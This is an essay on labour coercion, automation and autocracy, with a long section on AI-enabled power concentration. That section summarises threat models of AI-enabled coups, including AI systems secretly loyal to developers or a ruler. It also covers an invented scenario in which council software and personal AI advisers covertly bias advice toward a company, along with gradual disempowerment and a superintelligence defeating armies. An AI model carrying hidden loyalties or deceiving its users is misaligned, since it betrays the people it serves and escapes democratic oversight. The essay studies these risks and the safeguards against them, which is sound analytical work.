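Carelessness does more harm when many people's work has to fit together. If a product goes through twenty steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it, about 82 percent of the products are good when each step goes right 99 percent of the time, but only about 12 percent are when each goes right 90 percent of the time. A cotton planter whose slaves spoiled one boll in ten still had nine-tenths of his crop. A loss of trust between firms also does more harm when they depend on each other. A supplier who fears that officials will seize his stock may hold less of it, and every factory that relies on him may then have to stop when a delivery is late.

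Skilled people can also leave to escape coercion. About three million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, many of them young and well trained. But a government willing to shoot people at the border can keep most of them in. After East Germany built the Berlin Wall, its ruling party stayed in power for another 28 years.

Employers have also closed off workers' alternatives. After Britain freed the slaves in its Caribbean colonies in 1838, plantation owners wanted workers who had few alternatives to the plantation. Dippel, Greif and Trefler, in *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, study fourteen sugar islands up to 1913 and describe how owners could lobby the government to evict and jail people who farmed small plots without legal title. In the worked example, the skilled worker earns 200 because she could earn about that much elsewhere. If the ruler closed off her alternatives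 and her wage fell to 120, he would keep 180 without posting guards at her workplace, and she would look like an ordinary employee.

Coercion of workers continued well after industrialisation began. INET's *between free and forced labor* recounts that Britain treated a worker's breach of an employment contract as a crime until 1875, decades after it had become the world's leading industrial economy.

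### A model of labour coercion

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a mathematical model that supports only part of the argument. An employer first spends money on "guns", which stand for guards, confiscated identity papers, friendly courts and so on. He then offers a worker a contract. If she refuses, he does her harm worth g before she escapes to her outside option, meaning the best life she could have elsewhere, which is worth ū. She will therefore accept any contract worth at least

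ū − g

to her. If she accepts, she chooses how much effort to make. Effort, a, is the probability that her work succeeds. The employer pays her a bonus if it does and can punish her if it doesn't.

Each extra unit of g lets the employer cut the bonus by one unit. He saves this money only when the work succeeds, so guns save him a × g on average. Suppose they cost him g²/20. He will buy them until the last unit costs as much as it saves, which happens when g = 10a. He chooses g = 5 if effort is 0.5 and g = 8 if it is 0.8, so he uses more coercion when he wants her to work harder.

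In this model, coercion makes people work harder, contrary to the assumption in the worked example. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this may explain why the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman found that slaves in the American South were highly productive. Fogel and Engerman also argued that slavery may have been efficient, but in the model coercion always reduces the combined welfare of employer and worker. With effort at 0.5 and g at 5, the worker loses 5, half in lower pay and half in punishment when her work fails. The punishment doesn't benefit the employer, who saves 2.5 in pay and spends 1.25 on guns, for a net gain of 1.25.

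Better outside options for workers reduce coercion. When the value of the outside option, ū, rises, the employer has to pay a larger bonus, so he settles for less effort and buys fewer guns. The worker gains more than the rise in ū. This is the part of the model that supports the argument, because educated people in a large economy can usually find work elsewhere.

Higher productivity has the opposite effect, because an employer spends more on coercing a worker whose success is more valuable to him. Economic growth therefore reduces coercion only if it improves workers' alternatives by more than it raises what their present employer can get out of them. For example, an engineer who knows only one secret weapons programme is more likely to be coerced than a programmer whom any firm would hire.

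Workers who expect a skill to bring them more coercion will avoid learning it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that coerced workers learn too little of what would make them useful to their present employer, and may even sabotage his equipment, because being more productive brings them more coercion. They put extra effort into skills they could use elsewhere. This is another reason forced labour is rare in work that depends on special skills, besides the anxiety Fenoaltea describes and the mistaken punishments Dari-Mattiacci describes.

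### Scarce labour

The model also helps with an old disagreement among historians about what happens when workers are scarce. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that scarcity encourages slavery and serfdom, because free workers become expensive to hire. Europeans, for example, brought slaves to Caribbean islands whose population had collapsed. Some historians argued instead that scarcity freed the serfs of western Europe after the Black Death, because lords had to compete for them.

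In the model either can happen. Scarce labour makes products dearer, which raises the return to coercion, but it also raises wages outside the coercive sector, which lowers it. Coercion increases if the first effect is larger. Here is an invented example:

| | Before the plague | West, after | East, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a serf's successful work | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| What he could earn elsewhere | 40 | 55 | 44 |
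| Difference | 60 | 55 | 66 |

Coercion falls in the West, where the difference shrinks, and rises in the East, where it grows. Eastern Europe did see a "second serfdom" as its population declined. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that western demand kept the price of eastern grain high, and that the East had few strong towns for serfs to run away to. They offer this as a plausible reading and do not test it against price and wage records. They also identify a third effect. If employers have to pay for guards before they know whether they will find anyone to coerce, a scarcity of workers discourages coercion because the money is more likely to be wasted.

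### Scarcity, abundance and trust

In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued more broadly that coercion is an adaptation to scarcity and trust is an adaptation to abundance. Trusting somebody is a risk, and people close to ruin have to avoid even good risks, just as a poker player with little money has to avoid games he would win on average.

Suppose a village needs 80 sacks of grain to survive the winter. If it trusts its neighbours, it gains 20 sacks nine times in ten and loses 50 the tenth time, for an average gain of 13. A village with 100 sacks would starve after one betrayal, so it has reason to keep everybody under tight control, but a village with 300 sacks can take that risk every year and grow richer. Ngo thinks that Western societies have only recently become this rich, and that people's instincts have not adjusted. He was writing largely about how people treat themselves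 and those around them, though he also mentioned Scandinavian prisons, which he thinks work better than harsher ones because they aim at rehabilitation.

One commenter objected that the history of foragers suggests the opposite. Hunter-gatherers built trust under scarcity by sharing food and caring for one another in illness, and they learned in bad times whom they could rely on. Despots, lasting inequality and large-scale war appeared where food was plentiful, as on the salmon rivers of the Pacific Northwest, or where farming produced a surplus. Ngo asked whether this was roughly the same as saying that trust is riskier under scarcity. He also replied that abundance exists at several levels. A civilisation may face a war that would be disastrous to lose while its towns and families are fairly safe, and it should then use coercion only at the level where the danger is.

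His second reply is sensible advice, but neither reply explains why abundance should have produced despots. The most likely explanation is that a salmon run or a full granary is worth seizing and easy to guard, and whoever controls it can make everyone else work on his terms. Abundance may therefore encourage coercion when it comes from one defensible place, even though it discourages coercion when it comes from many people's skills. Another commenter pointed out that a society can punish people more easily as it gets richer, because it can do without the work of those it locks up.

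Others brought up China, where surveys find high trust despite an authoritarian government. One reply was that people in such countries may call someone trustworthy if he obeys his superiors. Ngo liked this answer and said that authoritarian cultures have an impoverished idea of trust. He defined trust as letting other people do as they wish because you believe they will consider your interests. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes his claim harder to test, since anyone can dismiss a survey that contradicts it by saying it measured the wrong kind of trust.

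### Does a less productive coercer lose power?

Even if coercion always reduced output, a ruler might still prefer it. In the worked example, forcing workers to do the skilled task reduces society's output by 210, but the ruler loses only 70. If his opponents can raise half of whatever the workers keep, paying wages lets them raise 100, as much as he has himself, while using force leaves him with 30 and them with nothing. A ruler who worries about his rivals may well accept a loss of 70 to be safe from them. Acemoglu made a similar point about elites who tax the middle class to keep it weak.

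Most repression is meant to stop people from gathering in public squares, discussing certain subjects or joining a union, rather than to make them produce anything. Obeying these demands takes no skill or care, and the police can often see whether people have complied. By Fenoaltea's and Dari-Mattiacci's reasoning, threats control this kind of behaviour best. A government can pay its engineers well, let them choose their jobs and still jail them for criticising the president. Fear of jail may reduce their inventiveness a little, but probably much less than working under guard would.

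Competition from other countries might eventually hurt such a ruler, since a country that wastes its people's talents may fall behind its neighbours, including in military strength. But this threatens him only if a neighbour attacks or his own backers lose patience. Those risks depend on whether conquest benefits the conqueror and how often protest succeeds.

### Oil and minerals

A ruler who lives off natural resources needs few willing workers. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that a coercive employer controls an asset, such as land or capital, that makes people more productive working for him than elsewhere. When the asset is oil, it produces most of the income by itself. If an oilfield brings in 200 and the ruler pays foreign engineers 20 to run it, he keeps 180 whether or not anybody else in the country works well.

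Teodoro Obiang seized power in Equatorial Guinea in 1979. Foreign companies began pumping large amounts of oil off its coast in the 1990s, and he was still president in 2025, although much of the population remained poor. But he had already ruled for more than fifteen years without the oil, so it can't fully explain how he stayed in power. Studies of many countries disagree about whether oil helps autocrats. In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo published a study that followed countries over much longer periods. They found that countries did not generally become more autocratic as their resource income grew, so some oil states may have had autocrats for other reasons.

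Even rulers who rely on oil need some cooperation from workers. In late 1978 striking oil workers cut Iran's production by more than two-thirds, which did a great deal to bring down the Shah. Tens of thousands of oil workers had more power over him than millions of farmers did. Rulers can reduce this risk by hiring foreigners, whom they can deport, or by paying key workers very well. Replacing the workers with machines would remove the risk, and machines could also free rulers of countries without oil from needing workers' cooperation.

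## The argument that power concentration remains a danger

People who still worry about power concentration think AI could let every ruler replace the engineers, officials and soldiers who might refuse to cooperate, as machines could for the ruler of an oil state. They also make an older argument, which doesn't depend on AI, that competition between countries can produce powerful central governments that hardly anyone wanted.

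### Competition between societies

In *The Parable of the Tribes*, Schmookler (1984) imagines several tribes living within reach of one another. All but one want peace. The aggressive tribe wipes out one neighbour, and conquers another and remakes its people to serve the conquerors. A third flees to land that nobody else wants. A fourth defends itself successfully, but only by copying the aggressor's weapons and organisation. In all four cases the aggressor's way of life spreads, although most of the tribes did not want it.

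On this view, peace gets harder as the number of societies grows. If each society has a 90 percent chance of being peaceful, whatever the others are like, the chance that all of them are peaceful is 81 percent for two societies, about 35 percent for ten, and about one in 38,000 for a hundred. Schmookler, writing during the Cold War, saw some hope in the dominance of two superpowers, because peace then depended mainly on two governments.

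He thought this competition had pushed societies towards central control, because a single command can coordinate people and impose sacrifices on them, such as heavy investment while they are still poor. But he conceded to critics of central control that rulers don't know local conditions, that coerced workers lack enthusiasm, and that rulers without rivals let their countries stagnate. China's emperors, for example, limited the spread of firearms partly because they feared bandits at home, whereas no European king could stop his neighbours from acquiring them. Schmookler concluded that central control is better at using existing sources of power than at creating new ones.

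The parable therefore explains why powerful societies spread, but not why they should be dictatorships. If free people build richer economies and better weapons, competition favours free countries. Competitive pressure also varies from place to place. After the Mauryan empire broke up, Indian kings fought one another for centuries, but none built a lasting empire over the whole subcontinent. A defeated king could often keep his throne by paying homage to the winner, which Schmookler suggested gave rulers less reason to innovate.

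He also rejected the idea that interdependence leads to harmony, since a country that depends on its neighbour may have a reason to conquer it. So whether competition favours free countries depends on what makes a country strong. For the past two centuries, much of that strength has come from educated workers and large conscript armies.

### Whether democracy depends on industrial conditions

In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) asked whether democracy would outlast those conditions. Nearly all states have been dictatorships for most of the five thousand years since states first appeared, and democracy has been common for only about two hundred. Some small Greek states came close to proper democracy for a couple of centuries before losing it. This record alone gives little reason to expect the present trend to last.

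Garfinkel's explanation of the trend draws on work by Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. In a farming economy, the rich own land, which poor voters could easily divide among themselves, so the rich have reason to resist democracy. A car factory is much harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrial employers also gain from some of what voters ask for, such as schools. And they have more to fear if they refuse democracy, because city crowds can threaten a government, conscripts can resist the draft, and a strike in one industry can stop many others.

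Automation would undo much of this. If machines do nearly all the work, strikes and draft resistance lose their force, and owners no longer gain from having an educated public. If machines can also put down protests, owners have less to fear from refusing the public's demands. Owners would also have more to lose from elections, because a large population living on welfare payments would probably vote for heavy redistribution. Garfinkel estimated a roughly 80% chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies than today.

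That figure looks too confident. Garfinkel himself noted that Christianity and Islam have kept spreading for well over a thousand years, and nobody has surveyed enough social trends to say how often a two-century-old one reverses. Rich countries also have ten to fifteen times the income they had when industrialisation began, so they could afford to support people who lose their jobs, and comfortable voters may not demand much more. The theory also leaves out a lot. Autocracy has been spreading since 2005 in countries whose offices and factories still need people, so something besides automation must be causing it. Still, the central idea doesn't depend on the odds. It is that an unusual set of conditions made modern democracy possible and that those conditions may not hold, as *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) also argues.

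### A ruler who needs nobody's consent

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of influence that keep a government roughly in line with its people's wishes. One is explicit, such as voting. The other comes from the government's need for people to pay taxes, staff offices, enforce laws and fight. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need matters more than voting, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a state without it.

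In the earlier example of a skilled task, a ruler could force someone to do the work or pay for it. Now suppose that he can buy a machine that produces 300 at a cost of 50:

| How the ruler gets the task done | Output | Cost to the ruler | Ruler keeps | Worker receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forces a worker | 90 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Pays a worker | 300 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Uses a machine | 300 | 50 | 250 | 0 |

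The gap between 30 and 100 gave the ruler a reason to pay people instead of threatening them. The machine gives him 250 without wages or guards, and he loses nothing if the worker strikes.

His opponents also lose their funds, because they could raise as much from the workers as he had himself when he paid wages. With the machine, he has 250 and they have nothing. A ruler who fears his rivals might buy a machine that costs 220. He would keep only 80, less than he would make by paying wages, but he would be much safer. Some governments may therefore automate before machines are more profitable than workers.

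The ruler still depends on whoever supplies the machine's chips, software and electricity. If several companies compete to sell the machine, the price will stay close to 50. If only one company sells it, that company can charge almost 200 before the ruler goes back to paying workers. And if people have stopped learning the skill because they expect machines to take the jobs, he has no skilled workers to rehire, and the company can charge nearly all of the 300. The ruler then depends on one supplier instead of thousands of workers, and that supplier may end up with more power than he has.

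The same change could affect soldiers and officials. Ceaușescu fell when his army changed sides. In August 1991, a hardline coup in the Soviet Union failed largely because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. In the earlier example from selectorate theory, a ruler has to pay fifty supporters 2 each out of a budget of 100. If machines do the work of forty of them, he pays the remaining ten a total of 20 and can do as he likes with the other 80.

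A kind ruler could spend that 80 on clean water, which his generals would not have let him do before. Supporters of the wise-ruler model want him to have this freedom, but he would also be much harder to remove if he turned out badly. Most overthrown autocrats lose power in coups, which need soldiers who will turn on the ruler. Uprisings usually need soldiers who won't shoot. AI surveillance, which some governments already use, would also help him find opponents before they organise.

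Oil states partly show how a state that lived off AI might treat its people. Saudi Arabia and Oman give their citizens free schooling and health care but very little say in government. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI, is wrong to group them with Venezuela as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty because the government lives off oil and has no incentive to look after them. People in a state that lived off AI might likewise be comfortable and powerless. The comparison between oil and AI is weaker than it looks, since researchers disagree about whether oil helps autocrats at all, and an oil state still needs human police.

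### Seizing power with AI

An ordinary coup requires many people to go along with it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this requirement in three broad ways. A head of state might acquire military or government AI systems that obey him personally, developers might make AI systems secretly loyal to themselves, or a small group might have exclusive access to the most capable systems.

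Hadshar (2025) acknowledges in *Extreme power concentration*, a survey for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that mature democracies almost never have coups. But if coups fail in such countries because officers and officials refuse to take part, a government that replaces those people with AI loses that protection. Armed forces will presumably test such systems carefully, but an arms race could make them hurry. Plotters would also have to trust the AI with their lives, which might deter some of them if AI systems are known to disobey their makers occasionally.

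Hadshar thinks power grabs are most dangerous in combination with two other processes, one of which is economic. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. A company that could do as much with a few dozen people and many AI systems would not have to persuade its staff that a project was acceptable. If it also kept growing faster than everyone else, it could in theory end up with more than 99 percent of the world's resources.

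How worrying this is depends on how fast the leading country grows. No country earns more than about a quarter of world output. Suppose one starts with a quarter and grows by 20 percent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 percent. It would need about 37 years to reach 99 percent, which gives other countries plenty of time to copy its technology, steal it or form an alliance. If the leader doubled its output every year, it would need less than nine years. Nobody has ever seen an economy grow that fast, so the argument depends heavily on AI speeding up its own development.

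The other process is a decline in people's ability to understand what is happening. In a scenario Hadshar invented, an AI company holds three of the nine seats on a national council and supplies the council's software, which is secretly biased in the company's favour. The software drafts most proposals, assesses them and filters the news, so the company's executives get their way without a coup. When ordinary people ask their own AI advisers about a merger that would give the company still more power, the advisers defend it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a country where people vote for whichever candidate offers the best material benefits and are happy because they are getting rich, while a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment.

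### Losing control gradually

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control without anyone plotting to take it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide. A government that keeps human administrators falls behind one that replaces them, much as Schmookler's peaceful tribes did. Labour has received around 60 percent of American output for over a century, and households do most of the country's spending largely because their members have jobs. If wages disappear, companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want. The companies that gain can then spend some of the money lobbying against any law that would slow them down.

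Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them, and eventually what the existing law is. Ordinary people would have lost their influence, even though this might not strictly be power concentration, because perhaps no one person, company or AI system could override all the others.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one leave out the public's reaction. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways a loss of influence leads to further losses, but hardly any ways it provokes people to fight back. Jedlička expects conflict, possibly well before AI can do most jobs, because people respond to what they think is coming as well as to what has happened.

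History supports Jedlička up to a point. Industrialisation caused so much misery and unrest that governments introduced pensions, unemployment insurance and public schooling, partly to head off revolution. But the public had leverage then, because employers needed workers and governments needed conscripts. If AI takes that leverage away, a public that waits until most jobs have gone may have little left to bargain with. Jedlička may well be right that people will resist, but they have to do so early.

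### Carvalho's three amplifiers

The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). He presents his scenario as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that would be bad enough to deserve attention. He lists three developments that could make the effects of AI far larger than those of earlier automation.

One danger is economic concentration. Governments anxious for growth and military strength exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, and those companies absorb industries such as energy and logistics. They then become so important that they could bring a country to a halt by cutting off its access, much as a national strike does. Their position is like that of the supplier in the machine example, but on the scale of whole countries.

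Another danger is that institutions that depend on classes needing each other could break down. If armies and factories no longer need ordinary people, the rich have less reason to pay for public education, and no reason to support a universal basic income for workers who have lost their jobs. Carvalho compares those workers to the samurai, who were among the best swordsmen in the world but lost their place in society once conscripted peasants had modern rifles. The comparison also shows that technology can spread power, since rifles made governments more dependent on peasants.

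The last is a collapse in human skill. A student won't spend 50 on training if she expects to earn only 20 a year from the skill and thinks a machine will replace her after two years. With fewer skilled people to learn from, the next generation does worse still. AI could then overtake people partly because people had become less skilled. Carvalho thinks total output might shrink in this scenario, whereas in Hadshar's invented scenario the American economy triples in six years. Their political worries don't depend on who is right about the economy.

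### The argument from superintelligence

Some people go further and argue that superintelligent AI would end liberal democracy by default, even if a democracy built it first and it obeyed its makers perfectly. Suppose an American defence agency builds such a system, and the head of the programme decides to seize power. The president can order the army to capture the data centres, and Congress can pass a law demanding that the agency give up control. But if the AI can defeat the army, no one can enforce the order or the law. Democracy would then survive only as long as whoever controlled the system allowed it.

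On this argument, democracy has two ways out. AI might improve slowly, with many people controlling each generation of systems and no new generation strong enough to overpower all copies of the last. Or the AI itself might protect democracy and refuse orders to overthrow it. Its makers would then have to build it so that nobody could train this commitment out of it, which means that nobody could correct a mistake in the commitment either. (People might also hand final authority to AI on purpose, but that needs no seizure of power.)

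The argument is nearly conclusive if one accepts that a single AI system could beat any army. Much of the disagreement is about whether a system that far ahead of everything else will ever exist.

### What each argument assumes

These arguments make different assumptions, so the same evidence can weaken one and leave another untouched:

| | Speed of AI progress | Number of rival developers | Control of hardware |
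|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | AI good enough to replace soldiers and officials; a sudden jump makes a coup easier | One far ahead, or one leader commanding most of a state's AI | Plotters control the systems that a government relies on |
| Hadshar | Faster progress raises the risk, but some routes work without it | Few at the frontier, perhaps one | The best systems and most computing power are in few hands |
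| Kulveit and colleagues | Steady progress is enough | Any number; competition drives the process | No single owner needed |
| Carvalho | Faster and further than most economists expect | A few protected firms for economic concentration; any number for the other two effects | Expensive data centres, mostly in the United States and China, for economic concentration |
| Superintelligence argument | Fast enough that the newest system can defeat all the older ones | One decisive winner | Whoever controls the winning system controls enough hardware to run it |

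If AI keeps improving steadily and several companies remain close competitors, the superintelligence argument becomes much less convincing. A coup by developers would also be harder, because rivals could detect and resist it. A president who commanded his country's military AI might still manage one. These conditions would not weaken the argument about gradual disempowerment, because in that scenario close competition forces everyone to automate.

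### Whether concentration is a choice

In *All Watched Over*, Barak (2026), a computer scientist who works on AI safety, accepts that power concentration may be the default but denies that it is inevitable. He compares today's AI to the IBM mainframes of the 1960s, which many people on the left hated as tools of the military. A group of Californian hobbyists wanted small, cheap computers that anyone could own, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer. Barak admits that AI is moving the other way, towards ever larger data centres, but thinks legislators and the public can still decide how much efficiency to give up for freedom.

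Barak is also suspicious of people who say that AI is too dangerous for anyone but a few trustworthy people to control. There really were Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy period, and the National Security Agency was chasing terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance, but Barak thinks the loss of liberty wasn't worth it in either case. Hadshar takes the safety argument more seriously. A developer with no competitors would have less reason to cut corners, and fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons. But if everyone expects a single winner, they may take much bigger risks to win.

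Barak is right that no law of nature requires power to concentrate. But in Schmookler's parable, the tribes that chose peace could not keep it once a single neighbour turned aggressive. A country that limits its own AI for the sake of freedom needs other countries to do the same, or some way to stay safe if they don't. The parable suggests that agreement is easier with two leading developers than with a hundred, but having only two also makes it easier for one of them to seize power.

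### Physical limits and open models

Another reply is that no AI system could acquire the kind of power these arguments describe. In *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance*, Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, argues that superior calculating ability does not bring unlimited power over physical resources and social institutions. People control the electricity, chips and factories that an AI system needs, and somebody would still have to make the weapons for any secret army it planned.

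This is a good objection to stories in which one clever machine takes over the world in a week. It has less force against a government or company that already owns factories and police forces and uses AI to run them with fewer people. Mobutu ruled for decades without unlimited power over physical resources. Gradual disempowerment also doesn't require any machine to overpower anyone. Physical limits would still slow all of these processes, and the extra time would help anyone who wants to resist.

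Open models, which anyone can download and run, might also keep power spread out. The best of them are only some months behind the best closed models, so a company that tried to overcharge for its AI would lose many customers to free alternatives. That greatly weakens Carvalho's argument about economic concentration, which he says depends on how cheaply rivals can catch up. But while a six-month lag is small if AI doubles in ability every two years, it is a fourfold gap if AI doubles every three months. People also need hardware to run a model, so a government with a million times as much computing power as a citizen with a laptop would still have a vast advantage if both used the same one.

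Spreading AI widely has dangers of its own. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) draw on Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that freedom survives in a narrow corridor between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, by giving the state overwhelming powers of surveillance or by giving private groups so much power that the state can no longer govern them. Open models make an overly strong state less likely but an overly weak one more likely.

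### Proposed safeguards

Most of the safeguards that researchers proposed in 2025 and 2026 are meant to restore checks on power that people used to provide. Hadshar suggests training AI systems to obey the law, so that they would refuse illegal orders as a human soldier might. This would stop a president from using military AI to arrest the legislature, but not a ruler who changes the law first. When China's legislature abolished presidential term limits, an AI system that followed the law would have had no reason to object.

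Better computer security at AI companies and audits for hidden loyalties are meant to guard against developers and spies who might tamper with a system before a government adopts it. The audits work only if the auditors' tools can find what a more advanced developer has hidden. Protection for whistleblowers would make conspiracies harder to keep secret, but it will help less as companies replace the employees who might have spoken up.

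Several proposals would stop any one group from having the best AI to itself. Developers could share their strongest systems with the public when that is safe, and with legislators and independent auditors when it isn't. Governments could build data centres in more democracies, or sign contracts that stop either the state or a company from gaining too much influence over the other. Carvalho stresses competition policy, which would help prevent economic concentration but would do much less about his other two amplifiers, since companies that compete fiercely can still make workers unnecessary.

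Bullock and colleagues want governments to keep people in meaningful control of official decisions and to use technology that protects privacy. Human control addresses the loss of human refusal most directly, because an official who must approve an eviction or arrest can still refuse. But it makes government slower and more expensive, so Kulveit and colleagues would expect competition to gradually weaken it unless rival states accepted the same rule.

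*Position* proposes a tax on tokens, the small chunks of text that AI models process, and urges governments to pass it soon, while they still need their citizens' support. The tax could keep people who lose their jobs out of poverty, but it wouldn't give them back any power. A state that relied on it would get its money from AI companies instead of workers, and oil states are unresponsive because their revenue doesn't come from workers either. The tax would therefore have to come with protections for voting and free speech that a later government could not easily remove.

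Some safeguards could reduce one danger but worsen another. Hadshar points out that giving officials more control over AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for the officials to do so. Publicising the danger may also give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or persuade them to do it before somebody else does. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and none of these proposals quite amounts to one. The more modest ones, such as audits and legal limits on military AI, still look worth having, and will be easier to adopt while governments depend on people who can refuse.

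## Evidence on how well autocrats govern

If unchecked rulers hear too little bad news, have to please too few people and stay in power too long, their countries should do worse on average. Researchers have mostly tested this with economic growth, because nearly every country publishes figures for it. Growth doesn't capture many important things, including whether people live in fear, but admirers of Lee Kuan Yew and modern China usually cite it first.

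### The best and worst records

Easterly (2011), in *Benevolent Autocrats*, looked for developing countries whose income per head grew by more than 4 percent a year from 1960 to 2008. He found ten, and nine of them were autocracies. But 89 of his 102 countries were autocracies, so only about 10 percent of autocracies did this well, compared with one democracy in 13. All ten of the worst failures, where income per head shrank by more than half a percent a year, were autocracies too. (The absence of failed democracies may be luck. If democracies failed as often as autocracies, a group of 13 would still have about a one in five chance of containing no failures.)

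Autocracies can supply both the best and the worst records without being better or worse on average. Suppose that there are 100 countries of each kind:

| Growth per year | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| −2% | 10 | 0 |
| 0% | 20 | 10 |
| 2% | 40 | 80 |
| 4% | 20 | 10 |
| 6% | 10 | 0 |

If autocracies and democracies both average 2 percent growth, but growth varies much more among autocracies, the ten fastest growers and the ten slowest could all be autocracies. If every autocracy then grew one percentage point slower, autocracies would average half as much growth as democracies, yet the ten fastest growers could still all be autocracies. A list of the fastest growers is therefore almost no help in deciding which system a country should choose in advance.

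*Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term* (2025) calls this spread the "autocratic gamble" and describes it as one of the most firmly established facts in research on regimes. If the growth rates in the table lasted forty years, average income would multiply by about 3.1 in the autocracies and 2.3 in the democracies, because a few fast-growing autocracies would pull up the average. A supporter of autocracy could argue from this that the gamble is worth taking. But growth rates rarely last that long, and the people of the ten shrinking countries would get no share of the gains made elsewhere.

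Rulers may not cause most of the variation in autocracies' growth. Autocracies tend to be poorer, rely more on commodity exports and have more civil wars, all of which make growth erratic. When Easterly controlled for these and several other differences together, he no longer found a clear link between autocracy and volatile growth.

Failures also attract less attention. Easterly counted an average of about 42,000 New York Times articles for each successful autocracy and 5,700 for each failed one. China's size accounts for some of that difference, but a reader who judges autocracy by the examples that come to mind will still overestimate how often it succeeds.

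### Rulers who died in office

A failing economy can bring down a ruler, so a change in growth after he leaves may not be his successor's doing. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died of illness or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They found 57 suitable deaths since the Second World War and compared growth in the five years before each with growth in the five years after.

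If leaders made no difference, growth would change no more around these deaths than at other times. Let J be the variance of the change in growth around the deaths, divided by its normal variance. Let σ be the usual year-to-year variation in growth and T the number of years in each period. If successive leaders are no more alike than any two leaders picked at random, a leader who is one standard deviation better than average raises yearly growth by

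θ = √((J − 1) × σ² / T)

Jones and Olken used leaders' deaths in office to estimate how much individual leaders affect economic growth. They found that a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changes growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. For autocrats alone, the figure was 2.1 points, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. The effect was largest for autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature.

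These results show that some autocrats are much better for growth than others, but not that autocrats are better than elected leaders. Growth rose by an average of 0.4 points after autocrats died and fell by 0.5 points after democratic leaders died, a difference that chance could explain. Some individual changes were much larger. In Mozambique, income per head fell by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel, who ran a one-party communist state and fought a civil war. After he died in 1986, it grew by 2.4 percent a year.

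The main weaknesses are the small number of deaths and the short periods. Easterly followed the same countries for another five years and found that about 65 percent of any difference from the world's average growth had disappeared. At that rate, an effect of 1.5 points would shrink to about half a point, far too little to explain Singapore's growth, which stayed 3 to 4 points above the world average for decades.

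Easterly also ran a simulation to see how much autocrats would appear to differ if none of them affected growth. In Jones and Olken's data, average growth under different autocrats had a standard deviation of 3.29 points. The simulation produced 2.94 points from luck alone, because a few erratic years can give anyone a good or bad average. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 1.5 points that luck doesn't explain, the same as Jones and Olken's estimate for leaders in general. A larger dataset going back to 1858 leaves about 4 points, but some of that comes from lasting differences between countries and from rulers losing power after bad years. So autocrats probably affect growth, but a ruler's record is a poor guide to his ability. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to measure individual leaders' contributions and could distinguish few from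 chance.

### How often an autocrat raises growth

Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, tested whether good autocrats appear more often than chance would predict. They used data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010 and compared growth under each of 661 autocrats with a common benchmark. Even if no autocrat had any effect, about 2.5 percent (roughly 17 rulers) would appear significantly good, and as many would appear significantly bad. They found that 3.3 percent (about 22) appeared good and 6.8 percent (about 45) appeared bad. Chance could explain the number of good autocrats, but there were far more bad ones than it could explain.

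The study's main weakness is that it judges rulers against a common benchmark. A poor country with a long history of war may grow slowly whoever rules it, which will make its ruler look bad. Growth in autocracies is also more erratic than the test assumes, so more rulers are counted as good or bad by luck. Rizio and Skali tried many variations, including a separate trend for each country, and in nearly all of them bad autocrats remained far more common than good ones.

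They then checked whether growth had jumped when the apparently good autocrats took power. They found no significant jump and concluded that these rulers had mostly benefited from a boom that had already begun. That conclusion is too strong, because the test could not rule out an effect of 3 percentage points a year, which would be huge. Two of their estimates put growth about that much higher after the ruler took power, with a standard error nearly as large.

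Their results on recessions fit better with the argument that unchecked rulers are slow to correct mistakes. They found no autocrat who was significantly better than the benchmark at avoiding years in which income per head fell by 2 percent or more. About 15 percent of autocrats were significantly worse.

### Whether democracy makes countries richer

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) uses data on 175 countries to estimate that becoming a democracy raises income per head by about 20 percent in the long run. Dictatorships often fall during economic crises, so a new democracy may grow quickly just because it is recovering. To account for this, the paper controls for each country's permanent characteristics and recent economic history. The estimate is similar when the paper looks only at countries that democratised as part of a regional wave, which comes partly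 from outside the country. Acemoglu told MIT News that democracies end the favours earlier regimes did for their cronies and invest more broadly in health and education.

If the 20 percent gain comes over about 25 years, it adds roughly 0.7 percentage points a year to growth. That is worthwhile, but much smaller than the differences in growth between autocracies.

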